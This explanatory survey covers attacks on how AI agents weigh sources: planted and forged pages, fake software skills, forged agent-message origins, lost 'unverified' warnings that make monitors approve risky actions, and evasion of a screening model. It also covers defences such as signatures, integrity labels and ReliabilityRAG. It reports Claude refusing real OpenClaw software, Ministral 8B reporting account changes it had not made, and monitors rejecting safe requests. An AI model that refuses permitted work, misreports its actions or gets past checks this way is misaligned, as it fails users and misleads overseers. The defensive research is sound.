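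The odds rule would go wrong in the same way if it treated each page as an independent source. Suppose all four genuine sources in the recall example report a recall, which gives odds of 1,596 to 1 that there is one. An attacker then sets up trade news sites that list the lot as safe, and the agent gives each the genuine trade site's reliability of 0.70. Each new site multiplies the odds for "safe" by 7/3. Nine of them multiply those odds by about 2,050, enough to outweigh the regulator, the manufacturer, the wholesaler and the real trade site combined. Ignoring exact copies, as Gemini 3 Flash seemed to do, would not stop an attacker who writes nine different pages.

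The researchers also tried a defence prompt based on guidance from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The prompt ranked kinds of evidence in five tiers, required two or three independent sources for a claim, and told the model to treat everything it retrieved as potentially hostile. Overall attack success fell in all three models they tried, from 31.4% to 24.6% in Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% in DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% in MiniMax M2.7.

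The prompt stopped hidden text completely but was much weaker against the most successful attacks. In Gemini 3 Flash, synthetic consensus still succeeded 54.5% of the time, and the citation chain's success rate rose slightly, from 65.9% to 68.2%. Requiring independent sources probably helps less than it seems to, because three planted pages appear to meet the requirement. To check their independence, the model would need to know who was behind them, which it can't learn from the prompt.

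The software around a model also changed the results. Chen and colleagues ran the same three models inside OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with nearly default settings. Forged authority succeeded less often against DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M2.7, but its success rate against Gemini 3 Flash rose from 27.3% to 59.1%. The researchers didn't identify which part of OpenClaw was responsible. An operator therefore can't assume that a model tested on its own will behave the same way inside a product.

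### When the safest model refuses real software

Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score came with a tendency to reject real software, which the main test didn't measure. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked for help with ten tasks that called for an OpenClaw skill, an add-on that gives the assistant a new ability. OpenClaw is real, and all the search results in the clean runs were genuine. Claude still rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe in eight of the ten cases, and gave no useful answer in any of them. GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten sensibly.

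The researchers then planted three pages recommending a skill that didn't exist. In ten trials each, Claude refused every time, while GPT-5.4 mini accepted the fake skill every time and gave the user a command to install it. On a similar set of 18 attacks across three kinds of assistant software, Claude accepted none, GPT-5.4 mini accepted 17 and GPT-5.5 accepted 16. GPT-5.4 mini's rate was far higher than the 0.8% it scored in the main test. If it resisted the attacks in the main test by drawing on prior knowledge, it may have had little to draw on for software this new.

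Claude's refusals seem to have been specific to OpenClaw and to risky actions. It rejected no legitimate software in small clean tests on another assistant and on ordinary developer tools. When the researchers changed four of the tasks so that the skill only read information, such as reporting flight prices instead of booking a flight, Claude stopped calling OpenClaw illegitimate, but it still failed to give a useful answer in three-quarters of those cases.

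### One false article among thousands

SearchGEO's single forged authority succeeded 14.2% of the time on average. Shah and Ozgur (2026) found a much larger effect in *The Synthetic Web*. They generated four artificial internets with thousands of linked articles whose accuracy they knew, and let agents search and read without limit. In the attacked condition, the researchers placed one false but plausible article at the top of the results for the agent's first search.

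GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% without a false article to 18.2% with one. Among older OpenAI models, o3 fell from 48.4% to 16.7%, o1 from 39.0% to 8.4%, and GPT-4o from 27.2% to 3.8%. Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right with or without the false article. All of these models are now out of date. People who answered a sample of the questions scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, so a careful reader could still find the right answer.

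The agents hardly reacted to the conflict between the false article and the others. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 calls to its search and reading tools per question in the normal condition and 6.61 in the attacked one. The models also remained highly confident in their wrong answers.

The percentages from the two experiments aren't directly comparable, because SearchGEO counts recommendations of the attacker's product, while the Synthetic Web counts all wrong answers, including those unrelated to the planted article. The most important difference is probably how much a model can answer from memory. Shah and Ozgur excluded any question that a strong model could answer without searching, whereas SearchGEO asked about subjects such as diabetes supplements and password managers, about which a model has already learned a good deal in training. The Synthetic Web is the closer match for the pharmacy agent,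 because no model can have learned in training whether a particular lot was recalled last week.

### Does a tool result count for more than plain text?

The channel through which a claim arrives might affect how much an agent trusts it. The answer to a database lookup arrives as a tool result, in a special format, and the agent may give it more weight than an ordinary sentence. This would be dangerous in systems that read from stores they also write to, because an agent could save an unchecked guess as a note, retrieve it days later and treat it as a finding.

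In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5, since succeeded by Opus 5.5, to report the colour code of a named item or abstain. The model adopted a wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when it appeared in a tool result, but in none of the 22 scorable trials when it appeared in an earlier statement by the assistant. When Bronder repeated the test four days later, the model adopted the code in 7 of 24 trials with the tool result and none of 24 with the assistant's statement. The difference was still statistically significant, but Bronder couldn't explain why the rate for tool results had halved.

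The third study compared plain text and tool results more fairly. The user announced in advance that two records would follow, one as a tool result and one as ordinary text, and asked the model to inspect both. The model adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the text. Tool results may therefore have had an advantage earlier because the model had been instructed to retrieve a record, while the assistant's statement was never part of the assignment. The results show that an attacker may not need access to a tool if the agent expects to find its answer in text. The two formats may still not carry equal weight, since rates so close to 100% could hide a difference.

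### Telling true from false, or trusting less

Most of these experiments report how often a model accepted something false. That number can fall because the model has become better at spotting falsehoods or because it has become harder to convince of anything. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty, separates the two. It needs two rates: the hit rate H, which is how often the model accepts a claim that is true, and the false-alarm rate F, which is how often it accepts one that is false. From these it calculates

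d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. A higher d′ means that the model is better at telling true claims from false ones. A higher c means that it is more reluctant to accept any claim.

Suppose the pharmacy agent accepts 90% of genuine notices from the regulator and 40% of forged ones. After its operator adds a warning about forgeries, it accepts 60% of genuine notices and 10% of forged ones. Attacks now succeed a quarter as often, but the agent is no better at recognising forgeries, since d′ is 1.53 both before the warning (1.28 + 0.25) and after it (0.25 + 1.28). Instead, c has risen from −0.51 to 0.51 because the agent rejects more notices of both kinds. It now rejects 40% of genuine recall notices, which for a pharmacy could be worse than the original problem.

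Something similar seems to have happened to Claude Haiku 4.5 in the citation experiment. Without citations, it was wrong about 32.13% of true claims and 17.00% of false ones. Fabricated citations raised its error rate on true claims to 47.11%. If the reported drop of 6.52 points on false claims starts from the 17.00%, its error rate on those fell to 10.48%. If every error is treated as a wrong acceptance or rejection, d′ barely changes, from about 1.42 to 1.33, while c rises from about 0.25 to 0.59, which means the citations mostly made the model more reluctant to agree.

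In the OpenClaw test, neither model showed any ability to tell the real software from the fake. GPT-5.4 mini helped with all ten genuine requests and accepted all ten fake skills, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped with none of the requests and accepted none of the skills. On attack success rate alone, GPT-5.4 mini would have had the worst possible score and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the best.

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) applied this method to seven models under pressure from users. The models were GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro, three sizes of Ministral 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers picked questions that each model consistently got right or consistently got wrong, and had a simulated user argue for a different answer. Giving in counted as a hit if the user was right and a false alarm if the user was wrong. Only the two GPT-6 models distinguished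 well between the two cases.

Some users cited a source, which was real when they were right and fabricated when they were wrong. The models couldn't look up the sources. The citations made five of the seven models more likely to give in and four worse at telling correction from manipulation. An instruction to change an answer only on verifiable evidence mainly affected how readily the models gave in, and it made just one better at telling the two apart.

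The models did better when they had something to check. In a second study, Basta and colleagues had them act as customer-support agents that could change a user's account only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models never broke this rule, including some that had readily given up correct answers in the first study. Ministral 3B broke it mostly when users claimed authority, and Ministral 8B reported changes that it hadn't made.

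Bronder found the same contrast with Claude Opus 5. In one version of the colour task, the tool result included several warning fields, one of which marked the record as unchecked. The model still adopted wrong codes in 15 of 24 trials, about as often as without the warnings, but it accepted correct codes in only 3 of 12 trials, down from 11 of 12. The samples are small, and the model had no way to tell from a record whether the code was right. In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a tool that could look up the correct code. The model used it in all 144 trials and answered correctly every time, but the tool was always right and no attacker was trying to forge its replies.

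## Checking that a source is who it claims to be

The "verified source" wording in the trivia experiment was only a label, a claim about the message's origin written by whoever wrote the rest of the message. Proof of origin has to be something an impostor can't produce. Authentication checks for that proof without relying on the message's own text.

Messages between agents often reach the model with a label naming the sender but no proof that the label is correct. A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol that lets one agent send tasks to another. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) explains that under A2A the sender's credentials travel in the header of the web request, not in the message. The receiving server can check the header, but nothing ties the header to any statement of origin in the text the language model reads. If the text begins with a statement that it comes from the agent's owner, the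 model can't tell from the text whether that is true.

### How a digital signature works

A digital signature ties a message to a secret that only the sender should have. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes for federal agencies, describes the process. For a recall notice, it would go like this:

1. The regulator generates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the other one, the public key, which the pharmacy agent's operator stores.
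2. The regulator writes a notice giving the lot number, its status and the date.
3. The regulator's software runs the notice through a hash function, which condenses it into a short string called a digest. In practice, any change to the notice produces a different digest.
4. The software computes a signature from the digest and the private key, and the regulator sends out the notice and signature together.
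5. The agent's software computes the digest of the notice it received. It then uses the stored public key to test whether the signature fits that digest.

If an attacker changes "recalled" to "safe" in transit, the digest changes and the test fails. An attacker who writes a new notice can't sign it without the regulator's private key.

The signature covers only the text that went into the digest. If the regulator signs the status but leaves the lot number in an unsigned heading, an attacker can place a genuine safety notice for lot 141 under a heading for lot 114, and the signature will still be valid. An old notice also keeps its valid signature, so the signed text has to include the date, and the agent has to read it.

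The agent also needs to know whose public key it is using. Barker's *Recommendation for Obtaining Assurances for Digital Signature Applications* gives the example of someone who generates a pair of keys, signs a message and claims to be the President of the United States. The signature is mathematically valid. It shows that nobody has altered the message since the impostor signed it, but not that the President wrote it. An agent that takes the public key from the same page as the notice can be fooled in the same way, because an impostor can supply both.

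Ordinary software should run the test and pass the result to the model through a channel that outsiders can't write to. If the result is just a line of text in the prompt, an attacker can type the same line.

### Web pages, emails and files

Few recall pages come with a signature that an agent can test in this way. More often, the agent has to rely on existing checks for websites, emails and media files, none of which proves both that the source is the regulator and that its information is correct.

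| Check | What a pass shows | A false claim that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Web certificate | The agent has a secure connection to the address it requested | A recall page at a look-alike address that has its own certificate |
| Email domain authentication | The email had authorisation from the domain in its From address | An email with "FDA Recalls" as the sender's name and a stranger's address behind it |
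| Content Credentials | A recognised signer signed the file's history, and nobody has tampered with it since | A photograph whose signed history gives the wrong place |
| trust.txt | A publisher and an association each list the other | A member's mistaken article |

A web certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular web address. The certificate authority that issues it often checks only that the applicant controls the address, so an attacker who registers a look-alike address can get a certificate as easily as anyone else. Some addresses reveal more about their owners because not everyone can register them. According to the standard US government banner on the page for Barker's guide, .gov addresses belong to official government organisations and the lock symbol means the connection is secure. Checking for .gov would rule out most copies of the regulator's page,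 but it would not have exposed the false Royal Caribbean number, which scammers had put on a real federal site.

A single web address can also host code from several parties. A shop's page may run the shop's own program alongside scripts from an advertising company and an analytics company, and the browser treats them all as having the same origin. This is a problem under WebMCP, a draft standard that lets web pages offer tools to agents, because any of these scripts can add a tool or replace another script's. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives each script an unforgeable credential for the tools it registers. The credentials blocked every attack that tried to overwrite or remove another script's tools, all of which had succeeded without them.

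A malicious script still gets a valid credential for its own tools, because the credential proves what Lee and colleagues call "continuous possession, not identity". Labelling tools by origin therefore did almost nothing to stop hostile instructions in a tool's description, which succeeded in 69 of 80 runs without labels and 71 of 80 with them. Instructions in the tool's output succeeded in 42 runs without labels and 38 with them. Having a second model read the content before the main agent cut successes to 0 for descriptions and 2 for output, but an attacker who knew that model's prompt later got 15 of 16 attacks past it by moving the instruction into the tool's name.

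The main check for email is DMARC. Herr and Levine (2026) published its current version, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, as a proposed internet standard in May. DMARC builds on two older checks. SPF compares the server that sent the email with a list published by the domain's owner, and DKIM checks a signature the domain has added to the email. According to *RFC 9989 explained*, by the email security company Suped, an email passes if either check succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the From address. Without the matching requirement, a scammer could pass SPF with their own domain and still put the regulator's address in the From line. The domain's owner can ask for emails that fail to be quarantined or rejected, but the receiving system makes the final decision.

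DMARC directly addresses only forgery of an exact domain. *DMARCbis* (2024), the Internet Engineering Task Force's draft of the standard, leaves out look-alike domains and misuse of the sender's displayed name. The man who sent Marcia Hannon a payment form with the Swiss logo could therefore have passed the check from any domain he owned. A DMARC result would still give an agent evidence that the email's sender didn't write, provided the agent compares the domain with the airline's real one.

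Content Credentials do a similar job for images, videos and documents. They are signed records of how a file was created and who or what has changed it, and they follow a standard from C2PA, an industry coalition. C2PA (2025) stresses that they establish only that the record is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it and that its signer is on a list of trusted signers, not whether the recorded history is true. The history can also have gaps. If someone edits a file without updating the record and a later user adds a new credential, trust in the file rests on that latest signer.

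The signer may also not be the person or organisation the agent needs to verify. According to a 2024 draft of the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*, the software or device that produces the record signs it, and a named person or organisation can add a separate signature. A photograph of a recall letter could therefore carry valid credentials from a camera without any evidence that the regulator wrote the letter.

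News publishers can also use trust.txt, a text file on their websites, to list the associations they belong to. An association can list its members in the same way, so an agent can compare the two files. About 3,000 publishers took part in 2024, including the Associated Press. The comparison could catch an invented "drug safety institute" that claims membership of a real association. It doesn't help if the attacker has also invented the association, and a publisher that isn't on any list may still be honest.

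### Labelling messages as untrusted

When a message has no proof of origin, an agent's developer can at least add a warning. Han tested weak and strong warning labels on a message from another agent that asked for something harmful. The weak label showed only that the message had come through A2A. The strong label identified the sender as another agent and marked the message as untrusted, and the system prompt explained what the label meant. In some runs, the attacker also added one line claiming that the message came directly from the user.

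The table shows the percentage of 100 runs in which the model complied at least in part. Each figure combines results from five models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 Code.

| Agent software | No label | Weak label | Weak label, forged origin | Strong label | Strong label, forged origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 74 | 42 | 49 | 13 | 52 |
| OpenClaw | 84 | 69 | 86 | 28 | 23 |
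| Hermes | not measured | 72 | 71 | 34 | 52 |

Without a forged line, the strong label cut compliance by 61 percentage points in Claude Code and 56 in OpenClaw. In Claude Code, the forged line raised compliance under the strong label from 13% to 52%, making that label no better than the weak one. In OpenClaw, the strong label still worked with the forged line, and the small drop in compliance from 28% to 23% could be chance. Han couldn't isolate the reason for this difference because the three programs' prompts, permissions and memory all differ.

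The drops of 56 and 61 points are less certain than they look, because Han ran the tests without a label on a different day from the others, and OpenClaw had done much better without a label in an earlier study. In a smaller test with all conditions run on the same day, having no label still gave the worst results. The strong label also made performance on harmless tasks somewhat worse, by an amount that varied with the software and the model. The attack was also an easy one to defend against, since it used one fixed line, which is about the simplest forgery possible.

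The agent's own memory affected compliance more than the label did. In a further test with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Han gave the agent a record of an earlier task of the same kind. Averaged over four set-ups, compliance was 40% without a record, 81% with a record of success and 6% with a record of failure. In Claude Code with a strong label and no forgery, a record of success raised compliance from 10% to 80%, so an agent's notes can undo a warning that worked when the message arrived.

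None of these messages was signed. Han points out that the results don't extend to signed messages, because an attacker couldn't forge the origin in the same way if the receiver could verify it.

### How "unverified" gets lost

When agents pass information to each other, they also have to pass on any warning about its source. Suppose the first agent in the pharmacy's system notes that an unverified page, apparently the regulator's, lists the lot as safe. A second agent shortens this to "the regulator lists the lot as safe", and a third then trusts the claim as much as it would trust the regulator itself. The warning can be lost this way even if no agent lies and nobody tampers with the messages between them.

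Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested how the wording of an authorisation claim affects safety monitors, which are models that approve or refuse another agent's proposed actions. The test used 40 actions that would be fine with proper authorisation but risky without it, such as giving a contractor access to company data. In one version, the monitor read a statement, prefixed with "UNVERIFIED", that a planning agent asserted the action was authorised. In the other, it read only that the action was authorised.

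Removing the warning and the planner's name raised the approval rate from 5% to 60% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 9% to 98% in Qwen2.5 14B and from 48% to nearly 100% in GPT-4o mini. The warning had never worked on some monitors. For example, Qwen2.5 3B approved 4% of the actions when the note made no claim about authorisation and 99% when it included an explicitly unverified claim. Most of the eleven monitors were small open models well behind current ones, but the approval rate of the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash also rose from 6% to over 98%.

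Hu then measured how often ordinary processing removes the warning that a message is unverified. Summarising a message removed it in 10% to 13% of cases, and compressing messages into short memory notes removed it in 36% to 90%, depending on the model. In a complete chain with a summariser, a memory step and a monitor, approval of risky actions rose from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%.

The three monitors in the chain rejected between 47% and 100% of a set of safe requests when the warning was kept intact, and none without it. The word "unverified" seems to have made them more cautious about everything, much as fabricated citations did with Claude Haiku 4.5. The monitors were not good at working out which requests needed authorisation.

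Better summaries only partly solved the problem. When Hu switched to a summariser that kept the warning's wording 98% of the time instead of 59%, the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. The summaries tended to present the authorisation as a fact and put the caveat in a separate sentence at the end. Naming the authorisation's source didn't work as well as the warning. Qwen2.5 14B approved 87% of the actions when the note called the authorisation "requester-reported", compared with 16% when the note called it "unverified". An instruction to accept only verified authorisation removed the effect in two Qwen models, made it worse in a smaller one and led Llama to refuse many legitimate requests.

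Hu therefore proposes storing the status in a separate data field attached to the claim, so that no model can rephrase it. Hu didn't build or test this, but the proposal is sensible because ordinary code could read the field and give an unverified page less weight, however the summary was worded.

### When a verified identity earns too much trust

Proving identity can also backfire. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found this in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, using a test called TRUSTFORK. A lead agent divides work among four assistant agents, one of which has private instructions that make its advice risky, while the other three serve the user. The lead agent sees a description of each assistant, such as which model it is and whether it belongs to the lead agent's own model family. The researchers could change these descriptions without changing the models.

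The descriptions strongly affected whom the lead agent consulted. It obtained the risky assistant's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when the researchers reversed them. Hearing other opinions often failed to correct the problem. Across 16 combinations of model and software, the lead agent still acted on the risky response in an average of 72.0% of cases where another assistant had contradicted it. Even when the lead agent had to consult all four assistants and one recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available 84.0% of the time but decided the outcome only 25.0% of the time.

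Mao and colleagues tried three defences in three agent programs, with MiniMax M3 as the lead model. The defences were hiding the assistants' identities, proving that the displayed identities were genuine, and requiring a check before any change to the user's files. The table gives a score for the harm left at the end of the tasks, and lower scores are better. The last row counts improvements across all eight measures and all three programs.

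| Software | No defence | Identities hidden | Identities verified | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |
| Measures improved, out of 24 | – | 20 | 11 | 14 |

Verifying identities increased the final harm in all three programs, though hardly at all in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues conclude that verification made the risky assistant's label more credible. The results in OpenCode fit this explanation, but it is inferred from the outcomes, and in Pi verification improved most of the other measures. Hiding identities helped most consistently, but it still left slightly more harm in two of the three programs, and in OpenCode it raised the average time per task from 153 to 270 seconds.

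The proof showed which model an assistant runs on, but the danger lay in the instructions the assistant had received, and a lead agent can be certain of the model while knowing nothing about those. Hiding the model's name makes sense here because a brand is weak evidence about a particular piece of advice. A drug regulator's name is much better evidence about a recall, so the pharmacy agent would lose a lot by ignoring it.

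Timing also mattered. When the lead agent had heard all four assistants and corrected its decision before the first action, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks, compared with 56.5% when it corrected the decision after that action.

### Putting doubt about identity into the odds

Suppose the pharmacy agent can't tell whether the regulator's page is genuine and puts the probability that it is at 0.8. If an impostor would always list the lot as safe, the earlier formula for a page that may be forged, with q = 0.2, gives a factor of (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2)/(0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2) = 0.96/0.24 = 4, compared with 19 for a page known to be genuine.

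The other three sources still give a combined factor of 84 in favour of a recall, so the odds are now 84 to 4, and the probability of a recall rises from 0.816 to 0.955. The agent would have pulled the lot anyway, but doubt about the page can also change the decision. In the case where the wholesaler and the trade site only copied the manufacturer, the odds become 9 to 4 instead of 9 to 19, and the probability of a recall rises from 0.32 to 0.69.

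The doubt applies only to claims an impostor would want the agent to believe. If the same page listed the lot as recalled, that listing would keep its full factor of 19, because an impostor who always writes "safe" couldn't have produced it. This depends on guessing the attacker's aim correctly, since a competitor who wanted the manufacturer's drugs off the shelves would forge recalls instead.

The other sources also affect how likely the page is to be genuine. The probability that they all report a recall is 0.504 if there is one and 0.006 if there isn't. Combined with the figures above and even starting odds of a recall, their reports lower the probability that the page is genuine from 0.8 to about 0.2. The conflict is therefore a good reason to check the page's address or signature before acting. If the check shows that the page is forged, the page no longer counts as evidence and the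 probability of a recall is 84/85, or 0.988. If the check proves the page genuine, the factor returns to 19 and the probability of a recall to 0.816.

A genuine page can still be wrong. The regulator in the example is wrong about one lot in twenty, and a valid signature confirms only that the regulator issued the listing. A signature also doesn't help if the attacker has the private key, and NIST warns that the system's security depends on keeping that key secret. An attacker who can publish through the regulator's own system may not need the key, since the system will sign the false listing for them. In both cases the check helps the attacker, because it raises the weight of the false listing from 4 to 19. An agent that allows for a one-in-a-hundred chance of such an attack, even after a successful check, would use a weight of about 16 instead.

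## Fixed rankings of sources

Once a check has established who published a claim, the agent still needs to know how much weight to give that publisher. The simplest solution is a static ranking, an order or set of weights for sources that the operator sets in advance and that doesn't change with their performance. The table shows four forms of static ranking applied to the claims about the drug lot.

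| Form | Rule for the pharmacy agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Use only the regulator and the manufacturer | Safe, with a 0.32 probability of a recall |
| Tiers | Follow the regulator if it has a listing, otherwise the manufacturer, and so on | Safe |
| Fixed weights | Add up 2.94, 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85 on each side | Recalled, by 4.43 to 2.94 |
| Integrity labels | Dispense only if everything the agent has read is trusted | Not dispensed, because the agent has read a news site |

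The odds rule with unchanging reliabilities is therefore a fixed ranking too. The forms differ most when an attacker plants many pages. Nine invented trade news sites outweighed all the genuine sources under the odds rule, but they would have no effect on an agent that ignores unlisted sites or treats the regulator's listing as final.

### Integrity labels

An integrity label records how far the operator trusts a piece of data, and software uses the label to limit what the data can affect. The idea goes back to a model that Kenneth Biba published in 1977. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out its two rules. A program that reads data below its own level drops to that level, and no program may write to anything above its level. *Suspicious-Taint-Based Access Control for Protecting OS from Network Attacks* (2016) gives the first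 rule as a formula,

i(s) = min(i(s), i(o)),

where i(s) is the reader's level and i(o) is the level of what it reads. If the regulator's data has level 4 and the trade site's has level 1, an agent that reads both ends up at level 1.

FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), can work with just two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that anything derived from both kinds of data counts as untrusted. Software compares the labels with a policy before every tool call. Because the label is separate from the text, summarizing can't remove it the way it removed the word "unverified" in Hu's tests.

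Suppose the pharmacy's policy requires trusted data to dispense a drug lot but not to pull one. A false safety listing on an untrusted page then can't get a lot dispensed, but a false recall notice there can still take a good lot off the shelf, so the policy protects patients better than it protects the drug supply.

The main drawback is that low-trust labels spread. In *APPA* (2026), an agent's run keeps the lower of its current label and the label of each new input, so over a long task its label can fall but never rise. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* acknowledges that this can quickly become too restrictive. One remedy, the Dual LLM pattern, has a second model read the untrusted text so that the model planning the task never sees it.

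Some designs also let a label rise under strict conditions. Under *ClawMMU* (2026), only the owner can raise the authority of an agent's stored notes. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) requires support from at least two independent parties, each with its own authenticated channel or administrative domain. Two websites run by the same attacker would not meet that requirement, although they might look independent to a language model.

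Labels are less useful when the agent has to base its decision on outside information. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that such information can mislead an agent without containing an order. If the manufacturer's bulletin and a forged one both arrive as untrusted web pages, they get the same label. The agent defence CaMeL allows a more detailed policy, which could accept lot numbers only from certain sources. *SPA* (2026) warns that the protection then depends on someone writing each tool's policy correctly and completely.

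### Why operators fix the order in advance

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues for rules written by people over judgements made by a second model. Its example is a rule that lets an agent read files in one project folder. Software can check each access in constant time and gives the same answer every time, and the rule leaves an audit trail. A model that judges whether some other file is relevant to the task must guess what the user wants, and an attacker can influence the guess.

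If a pharmacy agent uses a fixed order of sources and dispenses a recalled lot, its operator can look up which source prevailed and why. The order also works from the first day, because it needs no record of past performance. And an attacker can't raise a site's rank by publishing accurate recall notices for a year before publishing a false one, which can happen when the agent learns from experience how much to trust each source.

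In April 2026 Wang and colleagues counted the security mechanisms in 21 agent products. Sixteen products let users limit an agent's scope, such as the folders it can open, and 14 let them write policies. None let users label data by how much they trust it, although eight academic papers had proposed ways to do so. The popular mechanisms mostly limit what an agent can do rather than which sources it trusts, so they are only indirect evidence for ranking sources. Some of the policies are plain text that the model has to interpret and obey, so they lose much of the predictability of fixed rules.

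A fixed ranking doesn't adjust when a source changes. During the Associated Press hack, an agent with the AP in its top tier would have kept it there for the ten minutes when trusting it did the most damage. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, make a similar criticism of agents' permissions, which stay the same after false input has corrupted an agent's beliefs.

### What happens when nobody sets an order

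An agent without a ranking still has to choose between conflicting sources. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) measured what models do when their memory of a user conflicts with a skill file, a set of procedures written by a developer. In one case, the memory recorded that the user deployed software to an old server address, the skill file required a new one, and the user asked the agent to start the deployment. Ordinary code checked which address the agent used.

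The benchmark has 52 such conflicts, divided equally among facts, output format, procedures and permissions. In the permission conflicts, the user's memory forbade an action that the skill file required or authorised. Pandey ran each conflict three times per model in three conditions and obtained 1,383 usable runs. The table shows how often the skill file won, as a percentage of the runs with a clear winner. The first figure in each cell is for runs with no stated order of precedence, and the second is for runs with a prompt saying that skill files take "absolute and total precedence".

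| Model | Facts | Format | Procedures | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 → 41 | 39 → 65 | 48 → 36 | 77 → 92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81 → 87 | 32 → 83 | 84 → 92 | 97 → 97 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 88 → 100 | 87 → 97 | 94 → 100 | 28 → 90 |

Without a fixed ranking, models followed the skill file between 28% and 97% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of conflict. Placing the skill file after the memory, nearer the user's request, made them follow it more often in all six comparisons on facts and procedures, by 6 to 28 percentage points. In format conflicts, the same move made both Llama models follow it less often. An operator who rearranges a prompt could therefore unknowingly change which source the agent follows.

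Stating an order of priority helped the two larger models, but they didn't always follow it. The paper's abstract says they still disobeyed in 3% to 10% of cases, but its results range from 0% for GPT-OSS on facts and procedures to 17% for Llama 3.3 70B on format. Llama 3.1 8B followed the skill file less often on facts and procedures when given the order, though those drops could be due to chance. All three are fairly small or old open models. Pandey also cites a larger test, ManyIH-Bench, in which the best of ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, resolved only 42.7% of tasks correctly when instructions had up to twelve levels of priority.

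These failures occurred with a ranking written into a prompt. Software that looks up each source's rank and passes only the claim from the higher-ranked source to the model would avoid them, but it would need to recognise when two claims conflict. It can't rely on the model for this, since the model didn't mention the conflict in 89% of the runs.

### ReliabilityRAG

A retrieval system usually does have an order, because a search engine returns its results in one. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use that order to filter out planted documents before a model answers a question. Their method has five steps:

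1. The model answers the question separately from each document, without seeing the others. The software discards any document that gets the answer "I don't know".
2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers and marks the pair as contradictory if it puts the probability of a contradiction at 0.5 or more.
3. The software finds the largest set of documents with no contradictions between them.
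4. If several sets are equally large, it takes the one with the highest-ranked documents, comparing the sets from the top rank down.
5. The model answers the question again, using only the documents in that set.

Step 3 requires checking every possible subset of the documents, and 20 documents have about a million subsets. A computer can check these in milliseconds, but the number doubles with each extra document.

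Shen and colleagues illustrate the method with five documents, two of them corrupted. The largest consistent sets are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}, so documents 3 and 5 must contradict each other, and document 4 must contradict document 1 or 2. The method keeps {1, 2, 3} because document 3 ranks above document 5. This is the right choice if documents 4 and 5 are the corrupted ones, but the illustration doesn't specify which two are. If they were 3 and 4, the method would keep a corrupted document. With a perfect contradiction test, the three honest documents would have formed the only largest set, so the tie means that the test made a mistake.

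In the recall example, the manufacturer, the wholesaler and the trade site form a consistent set of three, and the agent pulls the lot. The regulator's rank doesn't matter because there is no tie. If an attacker forges the regulator's page and controls the wholesaler's feed, the sources split into two sets of two, and the attacker's set wins the tie-break because it contains the top-ranked page. An attacker with enough low-ranked pages doesn't need the tie-break, because the agent compares sets by size before rank.

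### The guarantee and its conditions

Shen and colleagues prove that if the contradiction test is perfect and fewer than half of the documents are corrupted, the method keeps exactly the honest ones. Their other theorem allows the test to make mistakes but assumes the attacker corrupts at most a fifth of the documents. That theorem doesn't cover the five-document example, where two are corrupted.

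Let m be the number of honest documents, ε₁ the chance that the test wrongly finds a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between an honest answer and a corrupted one. The theorem requires

ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1)/((1 + δ)em),

where e is about 2.718, μ is a constant between 0 and ½, and δ is a constant between 0 and 1. The probability that a corrupted document gets into the chosen set then shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

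With 20 documents, four of them corrupted, and μ = ¼, ε₁ must be below 1.6% and ε₂ below about 25%. The contradiction model the researchers used was about 91% accurate on a standard benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those scores don't measure ε₁ and ε₂ directly, but give little reason to assume that the limits hold. The proof also assumes that the model's errors are independent, but one cleverly worded page might cause errors in every comparison with an honest answer.

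A simulation with ε₁ at 5% and ε₂ at 20% or 40% provides better support for small collections. The chance of keeping a corrupted document stayed near zero until about three documents in ten, or seven in twenty, were corrupted.

The theorems also assume that honest documents agree, so the method would treat a regulator's genuine but outdated page like a forged one.

### Accuracy with and without an attack

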